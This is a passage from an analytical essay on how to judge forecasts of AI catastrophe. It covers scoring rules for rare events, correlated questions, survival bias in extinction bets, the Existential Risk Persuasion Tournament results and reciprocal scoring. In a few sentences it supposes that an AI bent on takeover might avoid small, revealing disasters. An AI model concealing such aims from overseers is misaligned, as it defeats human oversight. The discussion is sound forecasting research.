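| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 10% | 1% | 20 | 45 |
| 1% and 10% | 10% | 180 | 100 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.1% | 200 | 470 |
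| 0.1% and 1% | 1% | 1,960 | 1,070 |

The figure of 20 is too low. The calculation assumes that the average lead follows a bell curve, but 20 questions at a true rate of 1% have an 82% chance of producing no events. An analyst who then estimated the standard error from the results would get zero. The 10% forecaster would give 20 questions with no events a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so that result wouldn't be very surprising even if the forecaster were right. The likelihood ratio is about 7 to 1 in favor of the 1% rate. It would take 29 questions with no events to bring the 12% below 5%. The figure of 200 has the same flaw, while 180 and 1,960 are sounder because the expected number of events is 18 or more.

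In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated exact binomial intervals instead of relying on the bell curve. They compared an earthquake forecast of 0.1% with one a third as high over 10,000 independent cases. On the Brier score, they would prefer the higher forecast if more than 12 earthquakes occurred and the lower one if fewer than two did. If the higher forecast was exactly right, there was still a 79% chance that they would be unable to prefer either forecast, or 70% on the logarithmic score. They recommend running this kind of check before looking at any data, which would also be good advice for anyone planning an AI forecasting tournament.

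### Scores close to zero

A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.000081. So does a forecaster who says that a fair coin has a 50.9% chance of landing heads. Nobody would care about the coin, but a tenfold error about a catastrophe could change how much a government spends on preventing it. The expected penalty under the logarithmic rule is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

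The penalty for the tenfold underestimate is 0.0141, nearly 90 times the penalty for the coin. The reverse mistake, saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%, has a penalty of 0.0067, so under this rule the penalty for an underestimate is about twice that for an overestimate by the same factor.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance, one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The forecaster who said 0% gets the better expected Brier score. Serafini and colleagues note that, in general, a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. Jewson wants meteorologists to abandon the Brier score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) is more moderate and favors the logarithmic rule for decisions about rare, high-impact events, such as drought in Britain.

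Karger and colleagues also recommend the logarithmic rule for existential risk. They oppose going further and deliberately penalising underestimates more than overestimates, which some scholars favour because missing a real threat to humanity is the worse mistake. They think forecasters should report what they believe and policymakers should decide how cautious to be, because the public will stop trusting forecasts inflated to protect people.

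The choice between the two proper rules can also decide who wins. If one of 20 forecast events occurs, the 1% forecaster has the better Brier score and the 10% forecaster has the better logarithmic score. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before the results come in.

Neither rule works as intended if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions about independent events, each with a 1% chance. A contestant who says 0% every time will beat all the honest contestants 82% of the time. In the other 18%, the logarithmic rule gives that contestant a score of minus infinity, but last place and second place both win nothing. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes this incentive and adds that common scoring rules also give contestants a reason to keep information to themselves. One remedy, from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*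 (2021), is to award the prize by a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning.

Seismologists made a more basic mistake in some of their experiments by ranking forecasts with a gambling score, under which each forecaster's reward depended on the others' forecasts. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is generally improper. In their 10,000-case example, with a reference forecast five times too high, a correct forecast had almost no chance of being preferred, while one three times too low had a 33% chance.

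### Pooling events that share a cause

If forecasts of rare events have to be judged in the hundreds, the obvious solution is to pool them. Among 200 different disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening, about two should happen, while a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance would have expected 20. The events have to be different because a thousand forecasts of the same catastrophe can be checked against only one outcome.

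The events also have to be independent, and AI disasters probably aren't. A sudden jump in what AI systems can do might lead to a cyberattack, an engineered virus and a market crash in the same year, after many years with none of them. If every pair of events has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, the 200 disasters are worth 18. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 20. By the Brier calculation above, separating 1% from 10% takes 180 independent questions if 10% is right, so at this correlation no number of questions would be enough. The 24 risks in the Delphi study, all forecast for the same five years, would be worth about seven independent ones at a correlation of 0.1.

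Adding forecasts of earthquakes, epidemics and bank failures from different decades would reduce the correlation. But a good score on that collection would mostly show skill at forecasting rare events in general, while the dispute is about AI. Questions about AI that resolve early also help somewhat, but they concern much smaller events.

### Only survivors keep score

For extinction, a short formula shows how lopsided the incentives are. Suppose a tournament pays each forecaster 1 minus their Brier score, and the true chance of extinction is q. If humanity dies out, nobody collects anything. If it survives, a forecaster who said p collects 1 − p². The expected payment is therefore

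(1 − q)(1 − p²)

which is highest at p = 0, whatever the value of q. The Brier rule is proper on paper, yet here it rewards everyone for saying that extinction is impossible. The logarithmic rule has the same defect, because the infinite penalty for saying zero falls due only when there is nobody left to pay it. A reputation for accuracy works like a payment in this respect.

In a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, anyone could buy "No" on extinction and be sure of a profit in every world where they can spend it. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is a large part of why the biggest markets don't offer the question. The distortion extends to related questions. If E is the event in the contract and X is extinction before the contract settles, a trader who ignores worlds without survivors will pay up to

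P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X))

Suppose a safety treaty has a 50% chance of being signed, and extinction has a 10% chance overall but a 5% chance if the treaty is signed. A contract that pays $1 if the treaty is signed is then worth 53 cents rather than 50, because traders can collect only if they survive. In practice the effect is small, since most markets close within a year and few people think extinction is likely by then.

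The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament knew about the problem. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, they tied most of the money to other things, such as persuading fellow participants, forecasting smaller disasters and predicting what others would say. This removes much of the financial reward for giving a low probability. It may not remove habits that superforecasters learned in tournaments where people always survived to score the forecasts.

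Another idea is to have survivors judge in hindsight how large the risk was. In a play-money market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, traders bet on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse. They had it at 38%. A poll of philosophers, superforecasters and possibly superintelligences is supposed to settle the market. But the people polled would know that humanity had survived, and it is hard to judge a danger serious after it has come to nothing.

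Some philosophers think our survival isn't evidence about the risk of extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that the historical record is no guide to events that would certainly have killed everyone, since nobody could have observed one in their own past. If they are right, the 1.11 for a quiet decade falls to 1 for extinction, and someone who gave a 99% chance of extinction by 2025 can say that our survival doesn't count against the forecast, because survivors were bound to find themselves alive.

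Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this argument. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, since a long history is more likely if they are. It makes no difference, on this view, that people couldn't have had evidence of their own extinction. Similarly, if a researcher picked ten young people at random and all of them lived to 100, that would be good evidence for their diet. The argument Thomas rejects treats humanity's survival as if the researcher had sought out ten centenarians, whom the researcher would have found however bad the diet was. If Thomas is right, forecasters whose predictions of extinction failed can't excuse the failure by saying that no one could have observed a success.

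### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

An ordinary bet on extinction is pointless for the pessimist, who could never collect. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this problem by paying in advance, as he explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth then, or if somebody has deliberately destroyed the world with an AI under their control.

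Doubling the stake may look like a 50% forecast, but the bet is also a loan. If r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average only if the chance of doom by 2030 is higher than

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

This is 50% at an interest rate of zero, 35% at 2%, 17% at 4%, and 0% at 5.5%. Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

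The price of a bet shows at most which side of the break-even point each person is on. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet, for €10,000, between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn expected human-level AI within five years and gave it about a 90% chance of causing doom. Someone who thought the risk was 5% could have taken Grilo's side on the same terms, so nobody could tell from the price which of the two estimates Grilo held.

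People also bet for reasons other than profit. Grilo wanted more money to donate to animal welfare. Colbourn explained in the discussion of his bet that he valued the publicity and wanted to show he was serious. A commenter there thought he could have got far better odds elsewhere. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce the bet as Yudkowsky's attempt to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

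In 2026 Colbourn also took $250 from Caplan and promised $500 in 2030. With less than four years to go, the break-even chance of doom is about 46% at a real interest rate of 2%. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, adds that he has never met a doomer who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and says they obviously should if they mean it. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by a particular date. It doesn't apply to someone who puts the chance at 10%, because they expect to have to repay the loan nine times out of ten. Borrowing also does little for people who would rather spend their last years trying to prevent the disaster, and they can't spend any money they set aside for repayment.

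The economist Robin Hanson has instead suggested trading tickets to shelters, which would still be worth something during the disaster. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* doubts this would help much, because people are so irrational about such risks and markets do so little to correct that irrationality.

### Forecasts that have had 25 years to come true

There is little evidence on whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. The funder Open Philanthropy reviewed old forecasts and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge and few came with a degree of confidence, according to *How feasible is long range forecasting*, which quotes the review. One example in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. This was fairly close to the actual figure of about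 6.1 billion, but it can't be used to assess calibration because it came without a probability.

The best study so far is Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other educated forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. They compared them with a formula that always predicts the base rate, calculated in hindsight from the actual outcomes.

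| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell over longer periods but did not disappear. In forecasts covering 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over anyone else, so the study doesn't settle whether to trust experts or generalists about AI.

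It is also very different from extinction forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they only used kinds of event that happened between 5% and 25% of the time over 25 years. The answer scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. With no option between 0 and 10%, forecasters could not have shown any skill at telling 0.1% from 1%.

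The 1997 group did forecast one event that more closely resembles an AI catastrophe, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave it an average probability of 11% over the next 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better, but the likelihood ratio in their favor was only 1.09 (0.89 divided by 0.82). If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others under both rules. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance that it wouldn't happen in those 25 years.

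The same people also gave forecasts for 2047 and 2097. The specialists' better record doesn't help us choose between the two groups' forecasts for these dates, because they are nearly the same, at 29% and 30% for 2047 and 40% and 42% for 2097.

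## Score the forecaster on questions that resolve early

Many questions about AI resolve within a year or two, so we can score forecasters on those instead of waiting until 2047, and give more weight to the catastrophe forecasts of whoever did best. This works only if skill at forecasting the short-term questions carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

### How far a good record carries over

Let r be the correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their accuracy on the long-run one. If both kinds of accuracy follow bell curves, and one measures them in standard deviations from the average, then

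expected long-run lead = r × short-run lead

Suppose Farah's short-run record is one standard deviation better than average. If r is 1, Farah has an 84% chance of being more accurate about the long run than a forecaster picked at random. If r is 0.3, the chance is 59%. If r is 0, it is 50%, so the short-run record is no help in predicting long-run accuracy.

Nobody knows r for AI catastrophe, because there are no long-run scores to calculate it from. There are reasons to expect it to be low. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, notes that superforecasters in one subject are not necessarily superforecasters in another. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that most of the evidence on how to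 forecast well comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Few people would put extinction in that range. Still, good forecasters tend to look up base rates and change their minds by sensible amounts, and these habits probably help at least a little with harder questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 partly to find out how short-run and long-run accuracy are related. They asked the same people to make forecasts for dates from 2024 to 2100, so that researchers could compare each person's early scores with their later ones.

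The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but the table in the same post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 were AI specialists. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction and a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the last stage the merged teams saw one another's forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. According to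 a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters.

The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-caused catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
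| Extinction caused by AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures are easy to confuse with the forecasts for all causes together. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 20% and 9%. In the interview, Karger mistakenly recalled the 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI.

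The superforecasters gave low probabilities for AI risks but still thought those risks mattered. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

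*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against its dangers. It relies on the XPT tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes, which it treats as the "gold standard", but warns that they may still be wrong.

### How the early questions turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. (The larger total apparently counts each date in a question separately.) Four of the 38 concerned what AI systems could do, and on these both groups had expected much less than happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes:

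| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
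| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column gives the likelihood ratios, which multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be strong evidence if the four questions were independent, but they all depended on how fast language models would improve. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the four would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent questions by the formula for pooled events, and the combined ratio would be roughly 5 to 1, which is still decent evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

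The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because they expected more technological change of every kind.

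Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Even if the gap were real and r were 0.3, the better group's expected long-run lead would be only 0.05 standard deviations. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on accuracy.

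Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule. The two rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also put the risk of extinction at zero, and its score on these questions is not a good reason to trust that forecast.

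The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

There could still be a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck pulls the measured value towards zero. If half the variation in short-run scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 will show up as 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14, which would probably not be detected. A strong correlation would be hard to miss, so the tournament offers little support to anyone who claims that the best forecasters clearly agree with them.

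Groups of good forecasters also disagree about AI risk. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record in contests, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe comes first. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares this with the superforecasters' 2.13% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. A takeover need not kill that many people, but this difference is hardly enough to explain so large a gap. Only 13 people contributed to the Samotsvety figure, and they may have joined the group because they already thought alike.

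Some of the short-run questions could not have shown who was right about catastrophe. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Avital Morris, who wrote up the institute's plans for future tournaments, points out that if worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, the results won't help anyone choose between them. For example, if both groups give an event a 60% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not the event happens.

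### The record up to late 2026

Most of the XPT forecasts predate ChatGPT, so later forecasts are needed to check whether people have improved since. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the results of a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during the year. The writer Benjamin Todd scored several groups, himself included, against 18 months of events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander describes a more recent forecasting failure in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

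| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey respondents (median) | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Survey respondents (median) | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Survey respondents (median) | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
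| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
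| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | When AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | 5% | happened in September | Alexander |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. The forecasters gave 5% to an event that then happened, which earned them a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of −3.0. One such miss proves little, but the errors keep going in the same direction. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

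Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He traces his own errors to two causes. When AI progress sped up in 2024, he forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how steady progress affects test scores. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, so the same amount of progress from 10% takes it to 20%, not 12%.

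Neither mistake was universal. The 421 survey respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, and they expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists. Earlier forecasters may have erred the other way. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions from 2021, which found weak evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Applying a fixed correction to every AI forecast assumes that the bias of recent years will continue.

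*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo summarise their grades as a pace, which is the speed of actual progress as a fraction of the speed in the scenario. They found a pace of about 65% for 2025, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised it to about 75%. If the scenario places an event n months after its publication and the pace stays at m, the event should happen after n/m months. The scenario has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication, so a pace of 65% moves it to the middle of 2029 and a pace of 75% moves it to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to take somewhat longer, because they think computing power and staff will grow more slowly.

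The grade depends on the averaging method and the choice of forecast curve. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories raises it from 65% to 75%. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 66% as fast as the published curve, which contained an error, but 104% as fast as the forecast the scenario's model should have produced. Even so, the scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, was closer on the pace of AI than most professional forecasters were.

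### An epidemic forecast that depended on a test

These records are about capability and money. One study connects capability to danger by asking the same people about both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in virus experiments.

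Most participants didn't expect AI to pass that test until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it to OpenAI's o3 model, which matched the top team.

The experts' own answers imply a forecast of roughly 1.5%, five times the one they gave, now that a 2025 model has passed the test. This is the best evidence available that underestimating AI can mean underestimating danger. But an expert who thought the test was years away may have pictured an AI that could pass it and also do much else, such as guide an amateur through months of laboratory work. On learning that a 2025 model had passed, that expert could reasonably decide that the test was easier than it looked and raise the forecast by less.

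The experts also thought precautions would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make a living influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An AI-caused catastrophe would still be about 8,000 times larger than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

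### Does being wrong about progress mean being wrong about danger?

Many worried people conclude that because the superforecasters missed AI progress, their 0.38% estimate for extinction must be too low. We can test this with the superforecasters' own numbers, because after the XPT the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world just as deeply.

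| Extinction by 2100 (medians) | Without the assumption | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The first column covers extinction from AI, and the second covers human extinction from any cause. The figures in the first column differ from those in the earlier table because only some participants answered the later survey.

The median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, so a superforecaster who became certain of it should raise their risk estimate from 0.225% to about 1%. If AGI arrives as early as 2030, people will have lived with it for 70 years by 2100 instead of about 30, which at a constant yearly risk raises the 1% to about 2.3%. On their own assumptions, the superforecasters could therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of up to ten solely because they underestimated AI capabilities.

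That is a large correction, and I would expect a careful superforecaster to take it into account, but it doesn't bring them to the experts' view. With AGI assumed, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without that assumption, so most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI arrives.

A later project by the same institute shows this even more clearly. It brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some very sceptical. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. But the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%, according to Hadshar. Benchmark results couldn't settle this disagreement, because both groups already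 expect AI to do well on benchmarks.

Their disagreement lies further along the route from a capable AI to a catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI is capable enough) × P(it is used or acts to do great harm, if capable) × P(defences fail, if it does) × P(over 10% of people die, if they fail)

Forecasts of test scores and revenue bear on the first factor, but the arguments XPT teams wrote down for low estimates were mostly about the others. Some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, or that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that AI would get control of those systems because it was so efficient, and that it might need to succeed only once. A forecaster who was wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad could still be right about any of these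 points.

The opposite inference, that good capability forecasts vindicate high risk estimates, has the same gap. Three quarters of the 421 people in the 2025 survey gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. They were also good at forecasting benchmarks. But respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Nearly everyone in the survey was also worried by the standards of the XPT, so the survey can't show whether more worried people make more accurate forecasts.

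They did worse on the questions closest to danger. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its own models during 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and the miss on weapons was an underestimate, so it hardly suggests that these people exaggerate. But the result suggests that accuracy on FrontierMath is a poor guide to accuracy on even the next step toward danger.

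Consistency is a useful check on both inferences. Anyone who counts slow capability forecasts against the superforecasters should also count fast ones against *AI 2027*, whose authors are among the more worried people in the field, but few people do both.

### Smaller harms as test questions

Scoring people on harms would be better. Deaths from AI-assisted attacks, large thefts by AI systems and accidents caused by AI in hospitals or power grids all require more than capability. Somebody has to misuse the system or lose control of it, and the defences have to fail. A forecaster who does well on such questions has shown some skill at estimating the later factors in the formula.

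The best questions are ones on which worried and sceptical people disagree. If one side gives an event 30% and the other 3%, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the first side if the event happens, and 1.4 to 1 in favour of the second if it doesn't. Morris wants to take as much care in rewarding people who find such questions as tournaments take in rewarding good forecasts.

Some questions about harm are different. Superforecasters in the 2026 panel gave a 70% chance to the smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050), and experts gave it 62%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio would be 1.13 in favour of the superforecasters, although many people will say that it proves the worried experts right.

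Estimating the rate of large harms from the rate of small ones also requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. A common assumption is that the number of events with at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), for some constant α. Suppose AI causes ten events with at least 50 deaths in some decade. A catastrophe with about 800 million deaths is 16 million times as large. If α is 0.5, we should expect 10/4,000 such catastrophes per decade, or one in 400 decades. If α is 1, we should expect one in 1.6 million decades. With ten events, the standard error of α is about α/√10, so an estimate of 0.75 would be compatible with both 0.5 and 1.

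Small disasters may also not predict catastrophe at all. An AI that deliberately takes control is a different kind of failure from a faulty medical device, and a system clever enough to do it might avoid causing small disasters that would expose it. A sceptic could then mistake ten quiet years for evidence of safety. A decade with many accidents might also lower the later risk of catastrophe, if the accidents frighten governments into acting in time. The number of accidents will probably rise as more people use AI, so a fair question would cover harm per use as well as the total.

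Questions about harm also need someone who will still be measuring that harm when the question is due to resolve. The 2025 survey had a fourth question about OpenAI's risk levels, on persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April, so the question never resolved. A question about something an outside body measures, such as deaths or insured losses, would have been safer.

The harms that most resemble a catastrophe are so rare that forecasts of them still take a long time to score. If one forecaster gives the 100,000-death epidemic a 0.3% chance each year and another gives it 1.5%, ten years without one would produce a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 in favor of the first.

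## Score forecasts against other people's forecasts

Intersubjective accuracy is how well a person predicts what other forecasters will say. An organiser can measure it within days, even for questions about extinction, because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 for using it widely in work on existential risk. Forecasters would predict other people's probabilities, as well as which questions others consider informative, which explanations they find insightful and which precautions they think would help most.

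A score that compares a forecast with other people's forecasts doesn't depend on what AI does. The score is useful only if people who try to predict one another also get closer to the truth.

### Reciprocal scoring

The method with the most direct test behind it is reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records.
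2. The organiser splits them into two teams that can't talk to each other.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster according to how close they came.

If f is the forecast and m is the other team's median, a suitable payment is

prize = A − B(f − m)²

for fixed sums A and B. A forecaster who says 3% when the other team's median is 2% loses B × 0.0001, and one who says 12% loses a hundred times as much. Nobody knows m in advance, so the best f is the value that the forecaster expects m to have on average.

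Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can do so with little effort. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

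Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the serious work and that the others know it. The prize must also be worth the effort, and everyone must expect people who do the work to reach the same answer. Then 500 million is the only answer that can win. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

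On AI catastrophe, people who have done the work for years do not reach the same answer. A second model in the same paper makes it possible to see what happens then. Forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, so they report a weighted average:

f = (a × b + c × E[m]) / (a + c)

Here b is what the forecaster believes, E[m] is what they expect the other team to say, a is how much they care about being right and c is the size of the prize. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters start with no opinion and that each then gets an independent, unbiased piece of evidence. E[m] then equals b, and honesty is the best strategy. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 20% and knows that the other team consists of superforecasters who will say about 1%. If they care equally about being right and winning the prize, they will report 10.5%, and a bigger prize would bring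 them closer to 1%.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records won't expect bias from one another. They recommend large teams for cases where one person has found rare information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. They would have judges rate written explanations to discourage laziness, and keep team membership secret to discourage collusion. These measures don't help much when the two teams have the same information and interpret it differently.

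### Tests on questions with answers

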